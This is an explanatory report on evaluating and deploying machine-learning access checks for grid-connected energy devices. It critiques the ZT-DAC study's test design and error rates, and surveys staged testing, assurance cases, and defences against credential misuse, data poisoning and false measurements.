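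An engineer should normally leave the requester's identifier out of the model's inputs. If most illegitimate requests in the data come from a few identifiers, the model can score well by memorising them, but will then miss an attack from any other account. *Pitfalls in Machine Learning for Computer Security* (Arp, Quiring and colleagues, 2024) describes a similar problem with intrusion detectors, which may learn a range of network addresses because the attacks in the training data came from there.

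The published list lacks two useful fields. It leaves out the certificate's expiry date, so only the rule stage can catch a service provider with an expired certificate. It also leaves out the value of the command, so the model would receive the same inputs for an order to discharge a battery at 40 kW as for one at 400 kW.

### A training target taken from a formula

A model also needs a target, the answer it should learn to give for each example. ZT-DAC's target is a reference trust score, which a separate program calculates with a fixed formula. The model receives the facts about each request but not the formula, its weights or the intermediate risk values. During training, it adjusts its predictions to match the reference scores.

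A good match therefore means that the model imitates the formula well, not that it can detect an attacker. If an intruder uses a stolen account at a normal hour and pace, the formula might give the request a score of 95. A model that also predicts 95 has no error in this test, even though the intruder gets in. Chandrasekaran and colleagues acknowledge that the test measures how well the model can "approximate and generalize" the reference scoring.

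The paper does not give the reference formula, but it is probably close to the one in the rule stage. The strongest influences on the model's predictions were address reputation, odd hours, recent denials and request rate, the same four risks used in the rule stage. If the formulas are similar, the engineer in the storm would probably fail both checks, and the learned stage would add little as an independent check.

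A utility that already has the formula could use it directly, with only a few multiplications and no prediction error. The experiment still has some value because it shows that the software works and that the raw facts contain enough information to reproduce the score. The researchers could later train the same model on a better target, such as engineers' judgements of past requests.

### Three regression models

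Chandrasekaran and colleagues used 5,248 records, 70% for training and 30% for validation. They compared three regression models, all of which combine decision trees to predict a number rather than a category.

A random forest trains its trees separately, but histogram-based gradient boosting trains them in sequence, with each new tree predicting the errors that remain. Suppose the average reference score is 88, and a request at 3 a.m. has a score of 80. The model starts by predicting 88 for every request. The first tree might predict that requests at night score 6 points below average, and the program might subtract a tenth of that, giving 87.4 for this request. Each later tree is trained on the errors that remain, and after many trees the prediction approaches 80. The method is called histogram-based because it groups input values into ranges, as a histogram does, which speeds up training.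 The third model, LightGBM, is another version of gradient boosting.

| Model | Mean absolute error | Root mean squared error | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Histogram-based gradient boosting | 2.07 | 2.79 | 0.89 |
| Random forest | 3.07 | 3.99 | 0.78 |
| LightGBM | 3.20 | 4.17 | 0.76 |

The mean absolute error is the average distance between the predicted and reference scores, in points. The root mean squared error gives large misses more weight. R² is the share of the variation in the reference scores that the model accounts for:

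R² = 1 − (root mean squared error)² / (variance of the reference scores).

This formula implies that the standard deviation of the reference scores is about 8.5 points. A program that predicted the average score for every request would therefore have a root mean squared error of about 8.5, and the best model reduces this by two-thirds. The researchers chose that model for the full system. The two kinds of boosting are similar, so the gap between them may come from their settings rather than the methods.

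These averages are a poor guide to access decisions, because only errors that cross the threshold matter. A 10-point error on a score of 60 doesn't change the decision, but a 2-point error on a score of 86 can block a legitimate command. If the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2.8 points, the model would deny about 24% of requests with a reference score of 87 and approve about 24% of those with a reference score of 83. It would be very unlikely to deny a request with a reference score of 95.

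Arp and colleagues recommend comparing a learned system with simple methods, including ones that do not learn. Linear regression, which fits a weighted sum, would be a suitable comparison for ZT-DAC. If the reference score is a weighted sum of risks, linear regression might do as well as ZT-DAC with the right inputs, and an engineer could read the regression's weights directly.

### Scoring again during a session

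ZT-DAC uses only the learned stage for repeated checks within a session. This stage updates the request rate and recent denials with every request.

Suppose an intruder takes over the aggregator's server at 17:10 and sends orders at ten times the usual rate. The request-rate risk rises, the score falls and the system ends the session. An intruder who keeps to the usual rate would avoid this. The normal rate also has to depend on the requester, because an order every four seconds may be normal for the aggregator's server but alarming from an installer's laptop.

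A single low score ends a session, so a legitimate requester whose score stays close to 85 is always at risk of losing access. Each denial also raises the risk value for the next request. A utility could grant access at 85 but revoke it only below, say, 80. Small changes in the score would then no longer interrupt legitimate work, but an intruder with a slightly suspicious score could also stay connected.

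### The testbed and its decision times

Chandrasekaran and colleagues ran the full system on PowerCyber, a testbed at Iowa State. Virtual machines stood in for DERs and users, and a software library simulated their DNP3 traffic. Both stages ran on an NVIDIA Jetson AGX Orin, a compact computer for running AI in robots and other equipment, and all requests went through it. A pfSense firewall enforced the decisions. The design includes a more advanced firewall that can identify users and inspect traffic, but the researchers left this for later work.

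| | Mean | Median | Fastest | Slowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule stage | 5.6 ms | 4.6 ms | 3.2 ms | 20.5 ms |
| Learned stage | 3.2 ms | 3.1 ms | 2.4 ms | 10.5 ms |

Together, the two stages take 8.7 ms on average, well within the 500 ms limit for an operator's command. The delay is riskier for fast automatic exchanges between devices, because the slowest rule decision alone exceeded their 20 ms limit. The measurements exclude time spent on the network and at the firewall, so the delay for a real command would be longer. A cheaper gateway computer might also be slower than the Jetson.

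### Errors in each stage

Chandrasekaran and colleagues count a refusal as the positive result, so their false positives are false denials and their false negatives are false grants.

| | Rule stage | Learned stage |
|---|---|---|
| Legitimate requests | 2,935 | 3,066 |
| False denials | 424 (14.45%) | 119 (3.88%) |
| Illegitimate requests | 2,313 | 2,182 |
| False grants | 0 | 234 (10.73%) |
| Correct decisions | 91.92% | 93.27% |

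The rule stage's lack of false grants is weaker evidence of security than it seems, because the researchers used the same role table to write the rules and to generate the data. They created illegitimate requests by breaking the policy, which is what the rules check for. An intruder who stole an aggregator's credentials and sent only permitted orders would not violate the role table.

The rate of false denials is more informative. It is high, at about one in seven legitimate requests blocked by the rule stage. The trust score is a likely cause, because legitimate requests in the data follow the role table but can still have an unusual hour or request rate. Chandrasekaran and colleagues attribute the result to a trade-off between security and availability, and suggest periodically recalibrating the rules with representative operational data. Counting how many of the 424 requests failed each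 condition would show whether the threshold of 85 caused the false denials.

The totals in the table also show that the two stages used different labels. The rule stage's labels count 2,935 requests as legitimate and the learned stage's labels count 3,066, so the labels differ for at least 131 requests. The researchers do not explain the difference, and they give no error rate for the two stages together.

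### Whether the model improved the system

Chandrasekaran and colleagues write that the learned stage "reduced" the rate of false denials to 3.88%. The complete system cannot reach that rate, because a veto leaves all 424 of the rule stage's false denials in place. If both stages had used the rule stage's labels and kept their published error rates, the combined rate would be between 14.45% and 18.33%, depending on how often both blocked the same legitimate request.

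A veto can still be worthwhile if it stops intruders whom the rules admit. But all 2,511 requests that the rule stage admitted were legitimate by that stage's own labels, so by those labels the model could only make the system worse. The learned stage's labels might classify some of these requests as illegitimate, in which case the model may have stopped a few.

The model may have had no effect. It refused 2,067 requests and the rules refused 2,737, so the rules could already have refused every request that the model refused. The researchers could settle this by publishing the model's decision and the rules' decision for each request.

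They also compare ZT-DAC with ordinary role-based and attribute-based control, and say that only ZT-DAC prevents lateral movement, in which an intruder uses one compromised device to reach others. Neither case study tests this claim. The first measures how closely the model predicts the reference score, and the second counts correct decisions on individual requests.

### Training records in the test

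Chandrasekaran and colleagues write that they sent the test set through the complete system. But the results for each stage add up to 5,248 requests, the size of the whole dataset, while a 30% test set would have about 1,574. The most likely explanation is that the test included the training records.

The learned stage may be less accurate on new requests than its published 93.27%, because that figure includes results on the records used to train it. It made 353 errors in total. In the worst case, all of them were among the 1,574 records not used for training, and its accuracy on new requests would be only 77.6%. The difference is probably smaller, since a model rarely fits its training data perfectly, but it can't be calculated from the published figures. The rule stage's error rates are unaffected, because its rules and weights did not come from training.

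*Chasing Shadows* (2025) reports an experiment on this kind of leak in models that detect software flaws. The researchers added 20% to 100% of the test examples to the training data and found that even a partial leak could inflate the results considerably. The problem is common. Arp and colleagues examined 30 papers from leading security conferences and found that 73% used at least some data that would not be available in practice, and 90% used data that were at least partly unrepresentative of the real problem.

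### Learning from operators' past commands

An alternative is to train a model on operators' normal behavior rather than on a trust formula. Blakely (2026), in *Checking DER Commands Against Grid Context Catches Credentialed Attacks Static Checks Miss*, checks each command sent to a DER against the commands operators sent under similar conditions in the past. These conditions include nearby voltages, the hour, the electricity price, system load and sunlight intensity. An order to discharge a battery might be normal during an expensive evening peak but unusual at noon, when solar power is plentiful.

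Blakely tested the method on two standard models of distribution networks, using measurements of price, load and sunlight from 2024. In four of the nine attack scenarios, the attacker sent only values that had already occurred on the target device. A simpler check, which looked up whether a value had appeared before, caught none of these commands. The check of grid conditions refused 91.7% of commands in an insider-abuse scenario and 64.4% in a DER-aggregation scenario. It also refused 1.28% of legitimate commands.

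These rates cannot be compared directly with ZT-DAC's because the data and attacks are different. But Blakely's experiment tests an attacker with valid credentials who sends ordinary-looking commands, a case that ZT-DAC's does not test. The check still let through more than a third of the commands in the aggregation scenario. Like the models for charging networks, it may also block a legitimate emergency order that has no precedent in its training data.

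### Data from a real grid

Researchers in this field mostly use synthetic data because organisations rarely share their access records. *MuSimA* (Jha, Sathya and colleagues, 2026) identifies only two public datasets from real organisations, both from Amazon. One contains eight anonymous attributes for each user and none for the resources. In the other, users with identical attributes sometimes have different permissions. Roy and colleagues also used synthetic data, testing Agentic-ZTA on 160 synthetic requests.

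Jha and colleagues built a program that generates synthetic access data. The user chooses how often each value of an attribute should occur, and the program assigns each attribute independently. This is useful for testing whether software can handle 100,000 users. But on a real grid, unusual conditions tend to occur together. A storm can bring night work, a burst of requests, unfamiliar mobile connections and damaged devices within the same hour. Data generated independently will contain few such nights, even though a false denial could do the most harm then.

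A utility could start with several months of logs from its own gateways, including the value of each command. It would also need work orders and outage reports, so that a reviewer could tell an emergency repair from an intrusion. Nobi and colleagues note in their 2022 survey that real access logs contain only about 10% of all possible requests. Engineers would therefore have to add test cases for rarely used permissions, such as those for a restart after a blackout.

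The logs should cover several storms, and each storm should be entirely in either the training data or the test data. If the utility divides the requests from one storm at random, the model can learn that storm's pattern and then appear to handle storms in general. Changes in staff and equipment need similar care. A new engineer has no history, and an experienced engineer's history becomes misleading after a move to the night shift. An aggregator that replaces its server may appear at a new address with an unknown reputation.

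Attacks are harder to collect, but a utility can generate them by employing a red team, authorised testers who behave like intruders. The best-known example comes from an office network at Los Alamos National Laboratory, with 58 days of records from about 16,000 computers. Larroche (2026), in *On Fair and Realistic Performance Evaluations for Graph-Based Lateral Movement Detectors*, points out that all its labelled attacks belong to a single simulated intrusion, and almost all come from one computer. A model that trains on the first half of that intrusion and detects the second half may still miss a different intruder. A grid dataset would therefore need several independent red-team sessions, with some kept entirely for testing.

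Labelling the sessions also takes work. In another dataset, earlier researchers had labelled all of the roughly 25,000 connections from compromised computers as malicious. Larroche examined the records more closely and found 1,359 malicious connections, 249 of them related to lateral movement. On a grid, a compromised aggregator's server would likewise keep sending legitimate orders alongside the intruder's. If a test labelled all of these orders as attacks, a model would score higher for blocking the legitimate ones.

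The choice of legitimate activity matters just as much. Some earlier tests on the Los Alamos data left out many harmless events, which made the attacks easier to find. When Larroche restored these events and repeated the tests, the average precision of one detector, Argus, fell from 32.27% to 0.09%. Average precision is the share of alarms that are genuine, averaged over different alarm thresholds. A utility should therefore keep the routine traffic of all its users in the test, including users the red team never touched.

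Chandrasekaran and colleagues plan to publish their dataset, add the more advanced firewall, use reinforcement learning to improve the access policy, and test the system in real time with hardware in the loop, which means connecting physical devices to a simulated grid. Physical devices would make the timing and the equipment's responses more realistic, but the project would still need a source of requests. The Central Iowa Power Cooperative could supply them. It will help with testing and evaluation under the three-year federal grant of nearly $2.6 million, according to Iowa State University's *Engineers build zero-trust, real-time cybersecurity tools to protect renewables on the grid* (2024). The grant runs until 31 July 2027, according to CyDERMS's *Current Projects funded by US Department of Energy*, so there is time to record at least one winter of the cooperative's requests.

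## Testing the check before it can block anyone

A utility can test a model on a winter of recorded requests to measure how often it would have blocked legitimate commands, without letting it block any. The utility needs to set a target error rate first, because a rate that looks small in a laboratory can be far too high on a busy network.

### Why a 3.88% error rate is too high

Suppose a utility's gateways receive 100,000 requests a day, 10 of them hostile. ZT-DAC's learned stage wrongly denied 3.88% of legitimate requests and wrongly allowed 10.73% of illegitimate ones. At those rates it would block

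99,990 × 0.0388 ≈ 3,880 legitimate requests a day

and catch

10 × 0.8927 ≈ 9 hostile ones.

Only about 0.23% of its denials would be correct. In general, if a share h of requests is hostile, and the check catches a share c of those and wrongly denies a share d of the legitimate ones, the share of correct denials is

hc / (hc + (1 − h)d).

In the test by Chandrasekaran and colleagues, about 42% of the requests were illegitimate, so 94% of the learned stage's denials were correct. The two calculations use the same error rates and differ only in h. CISA's voluntary guide, *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), accordingly advises operators to compare a model's false positives with how often true positives occur.

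| False-denial rate | False denials a day | Share of denials that are correct |
|---|---|---|
| 3.88% | 3,880 | 0.23% |
| 1% | 1,000 | 0.9% |
| 0.1% | 100 | 8% |
| 0.01% | 10 | 47% |
| 0.001% | 1 | 90% |

To limit false denials to one a day, the utility needs a rate of 0.001%, nearly 4,000 times lower than ZT-DAC's. The table is optimistic in keeping the share of hostile requests caught at 89%, because relaxing the threshold to reduce false denials usually lowers that share. The assumed number of hostile requests, ten a day, may also be too high, and on a day with none, every denial is false.

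### How much data a low rate requires

If the true false-denial rate is d, the chance of seeing no false denials in n independent legitimate requests is (1 − d)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when n is about 3/d. So if a test of n such requests produces no false denials, the utility can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 3/n. To show that the rate is below 0.001%, the utility needs 300,000 legitimate requests with no false denials, which is three days of traffic.

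Counting days is safer than counting requests, because requests are not independent. A battery that gets an order every four seconds produces 21,600 nearly identical requests a day, and a model that accepts one will probably accept them all. A three-day test may also include no storm. Ninety days without a false denial show only that fewer than about one day in 30 will have one, if future days resemble those 90.

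A formula is a poor substitute for counting false alarms. *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (2026) looked for hidden computing jobs in readings from real power meters. A textbook formula predicted false alarms in 0.12 of the 120 hours tested at one site, but they occurred in 37 to 110 of those hours, depending on the signal used.

### Why laboratory rates may not hold in service

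Normal work on a grid often looks suspicious. *Sherlock* (2025), a dataset from a simulated power grid, includes routine switching and maintenance as well as attacks. One detector caught 16 of 18 attacks but raised 33 false alarms, all during harmless events. Another caught 15 attacks and raised 94 false alarms, 30 of them during harmless events. The researchers had already removed many of the measurements affected by switching and maintenance, so a detector on a real grid could do worse.

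Results can also change when a method moves from a simulator to real equipment. Blakely (2026), in *Adversarial Process Disturbances at a Deployable Alarm Budget*, tested 11 detectors on a simulated chemical process and on a real test loop that circulates liquid sodium. Each detector trained on normal data from the process it monitored, and Blakely built the attacks the same way for both, with the false-alarm rate limited to 0.1%. The best classical statistical method flagged every sample affected by an artificial flow oscillation in the simulator, but only 6% in the test loop. The best neural network flagged every sample affected by a slow sensor drift in the simulator, but only 10% in the test loop.

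The two processes differ in other ways besides one being real and the other simulated, so the simulation may not explain the whole drop. Detectors that did relatively well on one process also tended to do relatively well on the other. A utility could therefore use a simulator to shortlist models, but not to predict their error rates.

No utility appears to have published how often a machine-learning access check wrongly denies access in live use. The closest evidence comes from *From Benchmarks to Production* (2026), which describes TAMIS, a system that monitors electricity production. Staff had previously received too many alarms. TAMIS ranks unusual readings in a daily report, and experts said this let them concentrate on the most serious ones. Most of the remaining false alarms came from events unlike the training data.

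An access check must decide on each command immediately, so it cannot wait until the end of the day to rank its cases. The main cause of false alarms is probably the same, though.

### Setting the threshold from the cost of each error

The threshold should depend on what each kind of error costs. Let p be the probability that a request is hostile, D the cost of a false denial and G the cost of a false grant. Denying the request has an expected cost of (1 − p)D, and granting it has an expected cost of pG. Denial is therefore cheaper when

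p > D / (D + G).

The costs in this table are invented.

| Request | Cost of a false denial | Cost of a false grant | Deny if p is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read a meter | $1 (another attempt) | $50 (leaked data) | 2% |
| Open a breaker for planned maintenance | $500 (a waiting crew) | $500,000 (an outage) | 0.1% |
| Open the same breaker to relieve an overload | $200,000 (damaged equipment) | $500,000 (an outage) | 29% |

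The check should be stricter for a planned breaker operation than for a meter reading, but much more lenient during an overload, when a wrong refusal is also harmful. The system should detect the overload from its own measurements, since an intruder could label a request as urgent. EEPower's *Smart Substations and Digitalization* describes a similar practice in substation monitoring, where engineers set tighter thresholds for anomalies in protection equipment than for signs of a device's condition.

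A trust score of 85 does not mean a 15% chance that the request is hostile, because trust scores are not probabilities. An engineer can convert them to probabilities by grouping past requests with similar scores and calculating the share of each group that was hostile. These probabilities need correcting if attacks were more common in the test data than they are on the network.

The odds of a hostile request were 2,182 to 3,066 in ZT-DAC's data but 10 to 99,990 on the example network, about 7,100 times lower. Suppose a model trained on the ZT-DAC mixture gives a request a 90% probability of being hostile, which is odds of 9 to 1. On the example network, the same request's odds would be 7,100 times lower, at 9 to 7,100, or a probability of about 0.13%. That is just high enough to deny a planned breaker operation but far too low to deny a meter reading. This correction assumes that legitimate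 and hostile requests each look the same in the laboratory as in service, and that attacks are equally common for both commands.

By the same figures, ZT-DAC's learned stage would block about 435 legitimate requests for each hostile one it caught. Even if the written rules would have let every hostile request through, a veto saves money only where a false grant costs more than 435 times as much as a false denial. Of the three requests in the table, only planned maintenance meets this condition.

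### Five steps from old records to enforcement

CISA's AI guide recommends testing the model first on equipment built for testing, then on more realistic systems outside production, including ones with physical devices attached. The model should enter production only after enough testing on those systems, and at first for further testing. The guide leaves the pass marks to the operator, so this table suggests some for the utility with 100,000 requests a day.

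| Step | Move on when | Signs of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Split the data by time and site | The model meets its error targets on a later season and an unfamiliar site, and catches attacks that the rules miss | Good results only when similar records are in both training and test data |
| Replay old logs | It denies no emergency command, and engineers can explain every other denial | It blocks a command that once prevented an outage |
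| Shadow running | It would have caused at most one false denial a day over a full season, including a storm | Would-be denials cluster during repairs |
| Enforce on low-consequence actions | Staff clear every false denial before the work becomes urgent, and switching the model off works | Staff share logins or find ways around the check |
| Enforce more widely | Errors and delays stay within their limits for each added command and site | False denials rise after a change in staff, equipment or season |

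**Splitting the data.** In *Data4Cyber*, Sen, Bader and colleagues (2026) measured a laboratory network with solar panels, a battery and controllable loads every second during one normal scenario and six attack scenarios. Measurements from neighbouring seconds are almost alike, so splitting them at random causes the same leak as dividing one storm's requests at random. They found that random splitting made the results too optimistic. When they kept blocks of time together, five trained models raised false alarms on 48% to 98.5% of normal records.

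The problem was hard to see in the F1 score, a common summary measure that combines the share of attacks a model detects with the share of its alarms that are correct. The five models scored between 0.65 and 0.81. But their published error rates imply that attacks made up about 76% of the test records, so a model that flagged every record as an attack would have scored 0.86, higher than all five. A utility should therefore set separate targets for false denials and false grants, at the threshold it intends to use.

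The site split tests whether a model works at a substation it wasn't trained on. If a model trained on nine substations fails at a tenth, each new substation will need its own records before the model can help there. At a new production unit, TAMIS starts with a general model trained on the company's existing data, and experts then confirm or reject its alerts.

Engineers can replay old logs by sending past requests through the complete software instead of giving prepared data to the model alone. This can reveal missing fields, wrong time zones and rules that work differently from their description. The replay must use each record as it stood when the request was made. If it uses today's list of approved devices, it will deny requests from equipment that the utility has since replaced.

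The logs should include every emergency the utility can find. CISA's joint guide on Zero Trust warns that the period from which a system learns normal behaviour must cover all operating modes, and the same applies to the test. Engineers can fill gaps in the logs by recording commands during a drill.

In **shadow running**, the model receives a copy of live requests and records its decisions, but nothing enforces them. A network switch can supply the copy by duplicating its traffic, so the model cannot delay the original requests. *A Deployment-Oriented and Resource-Efficient Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Explainable DDoS Detection* (2026) describes an attack detector connected this way, with no means of sending commands to controllers. Any automatic response to its alerts would need a separate hazard assessment.

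O'Reilly's *Zero Trust Enforcement* advises organisations to stay in monitoring mode for as long as possible while other enforcement work proceeds. This is sensible, but a long trial is useful only if somebody reviews the results. Reviewing 3,880 would-be denials a day at two minutes each would take about 129 hours, a full day's work for 16 people. At that rate, the utility should end the trial and improve the model. If there is only one would-be denial a day, an operator can compare it with the work orders.

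Shadow running can also underestimate false denials because it does not block any requests. In ZT-DAC, each denial lowers the requester's next trust score. A blocked requester may also keep retrying the command, which raises the request rate. The trial software should therefore feed the denials the model would have issued back into its inputs, although it still cannot reproduce the retries.

Real attacks are too rare for the trial to measure false grants from them alone, so red teams can send hostile requests to a spare battery or a disconnected breaker. If the model catches all of 30 independent attacks, the utility can conclude only that the model misses fewer than about 10% of attacks of that kind.

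**Starting to enforce.** Firmware updates and non-urgent settings changes are suitable for starting enforcement, because they can wait for a review. CISA warns that security software with badly scoped blocking powers can disrupt operators' work or compromise safety-critical processes. The utility should also practise switching the model off while keeping the written rules in force. CISA's AI guide recommends setting performance and safety thresholds, and returning to the non-AI version if the system falls below them. In this example, more than five false denials in a day could trigger the return.

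The utility can then add one type of command or one site at a time. CISA wants every change to Zero Trust rules to go through the plant's formal process for engineering changes, with reviews by safety, operations and maintenance staff and a full backup before and after. Breaker commands need their own shadow trial even if the check worked for firmware updates, because they come from different people and follow different patterns.

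### Testing the delay

A correct approval that arrives too late has the same effect as a false denial. ZT-DAC's two stages take an average of 8.7 ms together, but a request that got the slowest decision at both stages would have waited 31 ms, not counting network or firewall delays.

A delay test should measure the time from when the sender issues a command until the device receives it. If the clocks at both ends aren't synchronized, the device can send a reply so that the sender's clock measures the round trip instead. Engineers should run the test on the real network, including any mobile connection, with encryption and logging switched on. They should repeat it with a congested link, a restarting gateway and a slow certificate server.

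They also need to test under load. If a gateway takes 8.7 ms per request and handles one at a time, it can process about 115 a second. That is far more than the example network's average of just over one a second, but requests can arrive in bursts. If 500 devices reconnect at the same moment after an outage, only the first 57 get an answer within the 500 ms limit for an operator's command, and the last waits about 4.4 seconds.

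If 99.9% of decisions meet the time limit, 100 of the 100,000 daily requests are still late. A utility that wants at most one false denial a day should include late decisions in that count and report the slowest decision as well as the average. Later decisions may be slower than any seen in testing, so the gateway also needs a fixed timeout and a rule for what to do when it expires.

*Cyber Attacks Detection, Prevention, and Source Localization in Digital Substation Communication* (2025) reports a test of software that discards suspicious measurement messages before they reach a substation's protection devices. With no attack in progress, the software discarded between 0.005% and 0.35% of legitimate messages, depending on the device, mainly because some arrived with an unexpected delay of more than 3 ms. Such devices commonly receive 4,000 messages a second on a 50 Hz grid, so 0.35% would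 be 14 lost measurements every second. A protection device may cope with scattered gaps but not with a long run of them, so testing should also record how many messages are lost in a row.

### Building an assurance case

Test results are more useful when an assessor can see which claim each one is meant to prove. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025) describes an assurance case as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a claim about a system is true. Engineers often draw this argument in Goal Structuring Notation, a diagram format that connects a main claim to smaller claims and their evidence.

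The main claim has to be narrow enough to test. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) recommends that the claim name the model version, the operating conditions, what the model is allowed to do and the acceptable risk. For the factory battery and similar ones, the claim might be "Model version 3, which can only lower the power limit on routine orders, will wrongly reduce at most one order a day and will answer every order within 500 ms."

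| Smaller claim | Evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The model rarely restricts legitimate orders | A season of shadow running | The season may contain only one storm |
| It recognises most intruders with stolen credentials | Independent red-team attacks | Real intruders may use other methods |
| Answers arrive in time | Load tests on the real network | Several faults may occur together |
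| A wrong score does limited harm | The written rule that sets the lower limit | The rule may contain an error |
| Staff can investigate a restriction | Logs of inputs, scores and versions | The log may not reveal why the score was low |

Agreement between the replay and the shadow trial proves little if both rely on the same incorrect device-health record. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* warns against pooling evidence without checking for this kind of shared dependence.

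Rare events are hard to test. A utility may restart its grid after a blackout only once in several decades, so it cannot measure a false-denial rate for those commands. Drills and simulations help, but their designers may leave out the condition that confuses the model. A utility can more easily defend the claim that the model has no power over restart commands, because an engineer can check that in the written rules. *Large Language Models as Explainable Cyberattack Detectors for Energy Industrial Control Systems* (2026) limits a model's authority further. Its detector only selects traffic for human review, so a false positive mainly takes up analysts' time.

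Test results for one version of a model do not necessarily apply after it is retrained. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) argues that certifying a single snapshot before deployment is poorly suited to systems that change in this way. A new version may have a lower average error rate and still deny a command that the old one allowed. Engineers can replay the same logs through both versions and review every decision that differs, but this covers only situations in the logs. If a utility requires a season of shadow running and retrains every month, it must either shorten the trial or always use a model that is several months old.

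Monitoring can show when the old evidence no longer applies. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026), a literature review, describes SMIRK, a system for cars that combines a safety case with a monitor for inputs unlike the training data. The review also covers work in which monitoring prompts engineers to update the evidence and repeat the safety evaluation. On a grid, a new aggregator or a change in working hours could prompt engineers to do the same.

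The third difficulty is explaining why the model denied a particular request. CISA advises operators to log AI decisions under an identity separate from those of users and machines. If the log also contains the inputs, the threshold and the model version, an engineer can rerun the decision. Rerunning it with a different time could show that the model denied a technician at 3 a.m. but would have allowed the same request at noon. This would show that the hour affected the decision, but not that it was a good reason to deny access.

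EEPower describes SHAP and LIME, two methods that estimate how much each input contributed to a model's score. They can help an engineer notice when a model depends on an irrelevant input. CISA considers it an open question whether such tools are adequate for OT.

Because of these gaps, limits on the model's authority are often the strongest part of the case. However badly the model performs, a high score can only lower the factory battery's power limit. But this rule covers only one battery, and a fault in the model could restrict a whole fleet, so the case also needs a limit on how much of the fleet the model may restrict at once.

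## How the model can be misled

A model that passes every test on recorded requests can still fail in service. An intruder can tamper with the model's data or send requests that look routine, and the grid changes after training. Most of these failures wrongly grant access, but some lock out legitimate staff, which an outsider may be able to cause deliberately.

### Intruders who behave like staff

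An intruder with a technician's password and the manufacturer's own programming software may not need malware. CISA's joint guide on Zero Trust calls this "living off the land" and describes it as especially effective on control networks because many old protocols lack authentication. The Polish attackers did some of their damage this way, using factory accounts and ordinary functions such as stopping a controller.

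A model can detect such an intruder only if the requests differ from legitimate ones in some input the model receives. Chen, Jacob and Zhang (2026) measured how hard this is in car charging in *Benchmarking Cyberattack Detection in Electric Vehicle Charging Infrastructure with User Updates*. Drivers at Caltech tell the charging network how much energy they need and when they will leave, and can edit both later. An attacker with access to the same fields could shift many cars' charging into the evening peak. The researchers found 51 genuine edits in 1,213 real sessions, some of them large. One driver cut a request from 68 to 34 kWh.

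The researchers then simulated 1,505 malicious edits and compared 22 families of models. The best model assessed both the new request and how it differed from the previous request. It caught 1,060 of the malicious edits (70%) and wrongly flagged 12 of 252 normal requests (4.8%). Several other models flagged no normal requests but caught only about 48% of the malicious edits. The best model accepted all nine genuine edits in the final test, but with so few, the true acceptance rate could be as low as 70%.

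Attacks on many cars at once were sometimes harder to detect than attacks on one. In the simplest type, the attacker requests enough extra energy to raise a car's charging rate by about 4 kW until the car leaves. This adds about 24 kWh to the request if the car has six hours left, which is easy to notice, but only 2 kWh if it has half an hour left, which looks like an ordinary edit. Together, 1,000 cars with half an hour left would still draw an extra 4 MW.

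As with orders to the aggregator's batteries, this attack shows up in the total, such as hundreds of edits within a minute, so the operator needs a fleet-wide limit. The operator can also ask drivers to confirm unusual edits in the app. Similarly, a grid operator can compare a technician's commands with the work orders. An intruder can copy a technician's usual hours and commands but will find it harder to create a matching work order in a separate system.

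### False records in the training data

If a utility trains a model on 90 days of orders from an aggregator's server, and an intruder controlled that server for one of those days, about 1.1% of the records show the intruder's activity as normal.

In *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems*, Ozbek, Ojo and colleagues (2026) trained 11 detectors on normal records from a water-treatment testbed, then retrained them with attack records mixed in. With an extra 1% of randomly chosen attack records, four of the detectors lost about half of their F1 score or more. The F1 score of one that measures the distance to the nearest training records fell from 0.85 to 0.34. To that detector, if the training data contain an attack, a later attack of the same kind is close to a "normal" record and seems harmless.

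Scores fell less for simpler methods that summarise the whole dataset. Principal component analysis, which finds the main patterns in the data, started lower, at 0.81, but never fell below about 0.77, even when the added attack records equalled 10% of the original data. The detector with the best score on clean data may therefore be a poor choice when the data cannot be guaranteed to be clean.

The experiment may exaggerate the damage to methods based on nearby records, because Ozbek and colleagues split most of the data at random between training and testing. Neighbouring seconds of the same attack could therefore be in both sets.

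A utility can detect this kind of damage by testing each new model on red-team attacks stored outside the training system. These tests may not reveal a backdoor, a hidden flaw that takes effect only when a request contains a particular pattern. *Analyzing and Mitigating Poisoning Attacks on Flow-Based Intrusion Detection* (2026) reports that altering 0.001% of the training data was enough to plant a backdoor in a model for general network traffic, with no loss of performance on clean data. On the example network with 100,000 requests a day, 0.001% is one record a day.

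Operators therefore have to protect the records first. CISA's AI guide advises them to know where their training data are stored and to control who can view or change them, including vendors with remote or cloud access. A gateway can also sign each log entry as it writes it, so that operators can detect later changes. A signature does not help if the intruder sent real requests through the gateway, so engineers should also exclude any period with a suspected break-in from the training data.

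Inspection is harder when the records never leave the charging stations. *Fuse and Federate* (2025) describes a detector that reached about 99% accuracy at ten stations. The stations train a shared model while each keeps its own data, which protects privacy but prevents a central team from checking the records. The researchers left resistance to corrupted training for future work.

### False health reports, reputations and measurements

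An intruder who cannot change the model may be able to change its inputs. In ZT-DAC, address reputation has a weight of 0.20, so it can move the trust score by up to 20 points. A request that scores 92 from an address with a perfect reputation scores 82 from an address with a risk of 0.5, which is below the threshold of 85. An intruder gains those 10 points by sending the request through a reputable company's network, and an engineer loses them if another customer has misused the same mobile network address.

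Device health has a similar weakness. The sample rule for the factory battery takes the health of the aggregator's server from the organisation's records, but those records may come from software on the server itself, where an intruder can falsify them. A "healthy" device that starts contacting unfamiliar addresses is one warning sign. Stronger evidence comes from a tamper-resistant chip that measures the firmware at start-up and signs the result, though many older devices lack one. Each health record also needs a time limit, or a report from before a break-in will still count.

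False measurements can mislead a check that compares commands with grid conditions, such as Blakely's, because a harmful command may look sensible if the reported voltages are wrong. Control centres already have a defence, because they usually collect more measurements than they need to calculate the grid's voltages. A program called a state estimator finds the voltages that best fit all the measurements, and a standard test raises an alarm if the measurements still differ too much from that fit.

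In *Topology-Transferable Detection of Deep-Learning False Data Injection Attacks Through Residual-Energy Separation*, Liu, Wu and Liu (2026) trained a neural network on past measurements to produce false ones that fit together well. In a simulated grid with 14 connection points, the standard check and four of five learned detectors caught none of them, although those four detectors had F1 scores of at least 0.989 on the older attacks they had trained on. On the most affected line, the false data shifted the estimated power flow by a median of 4.9 MW, about 16% of the flow.

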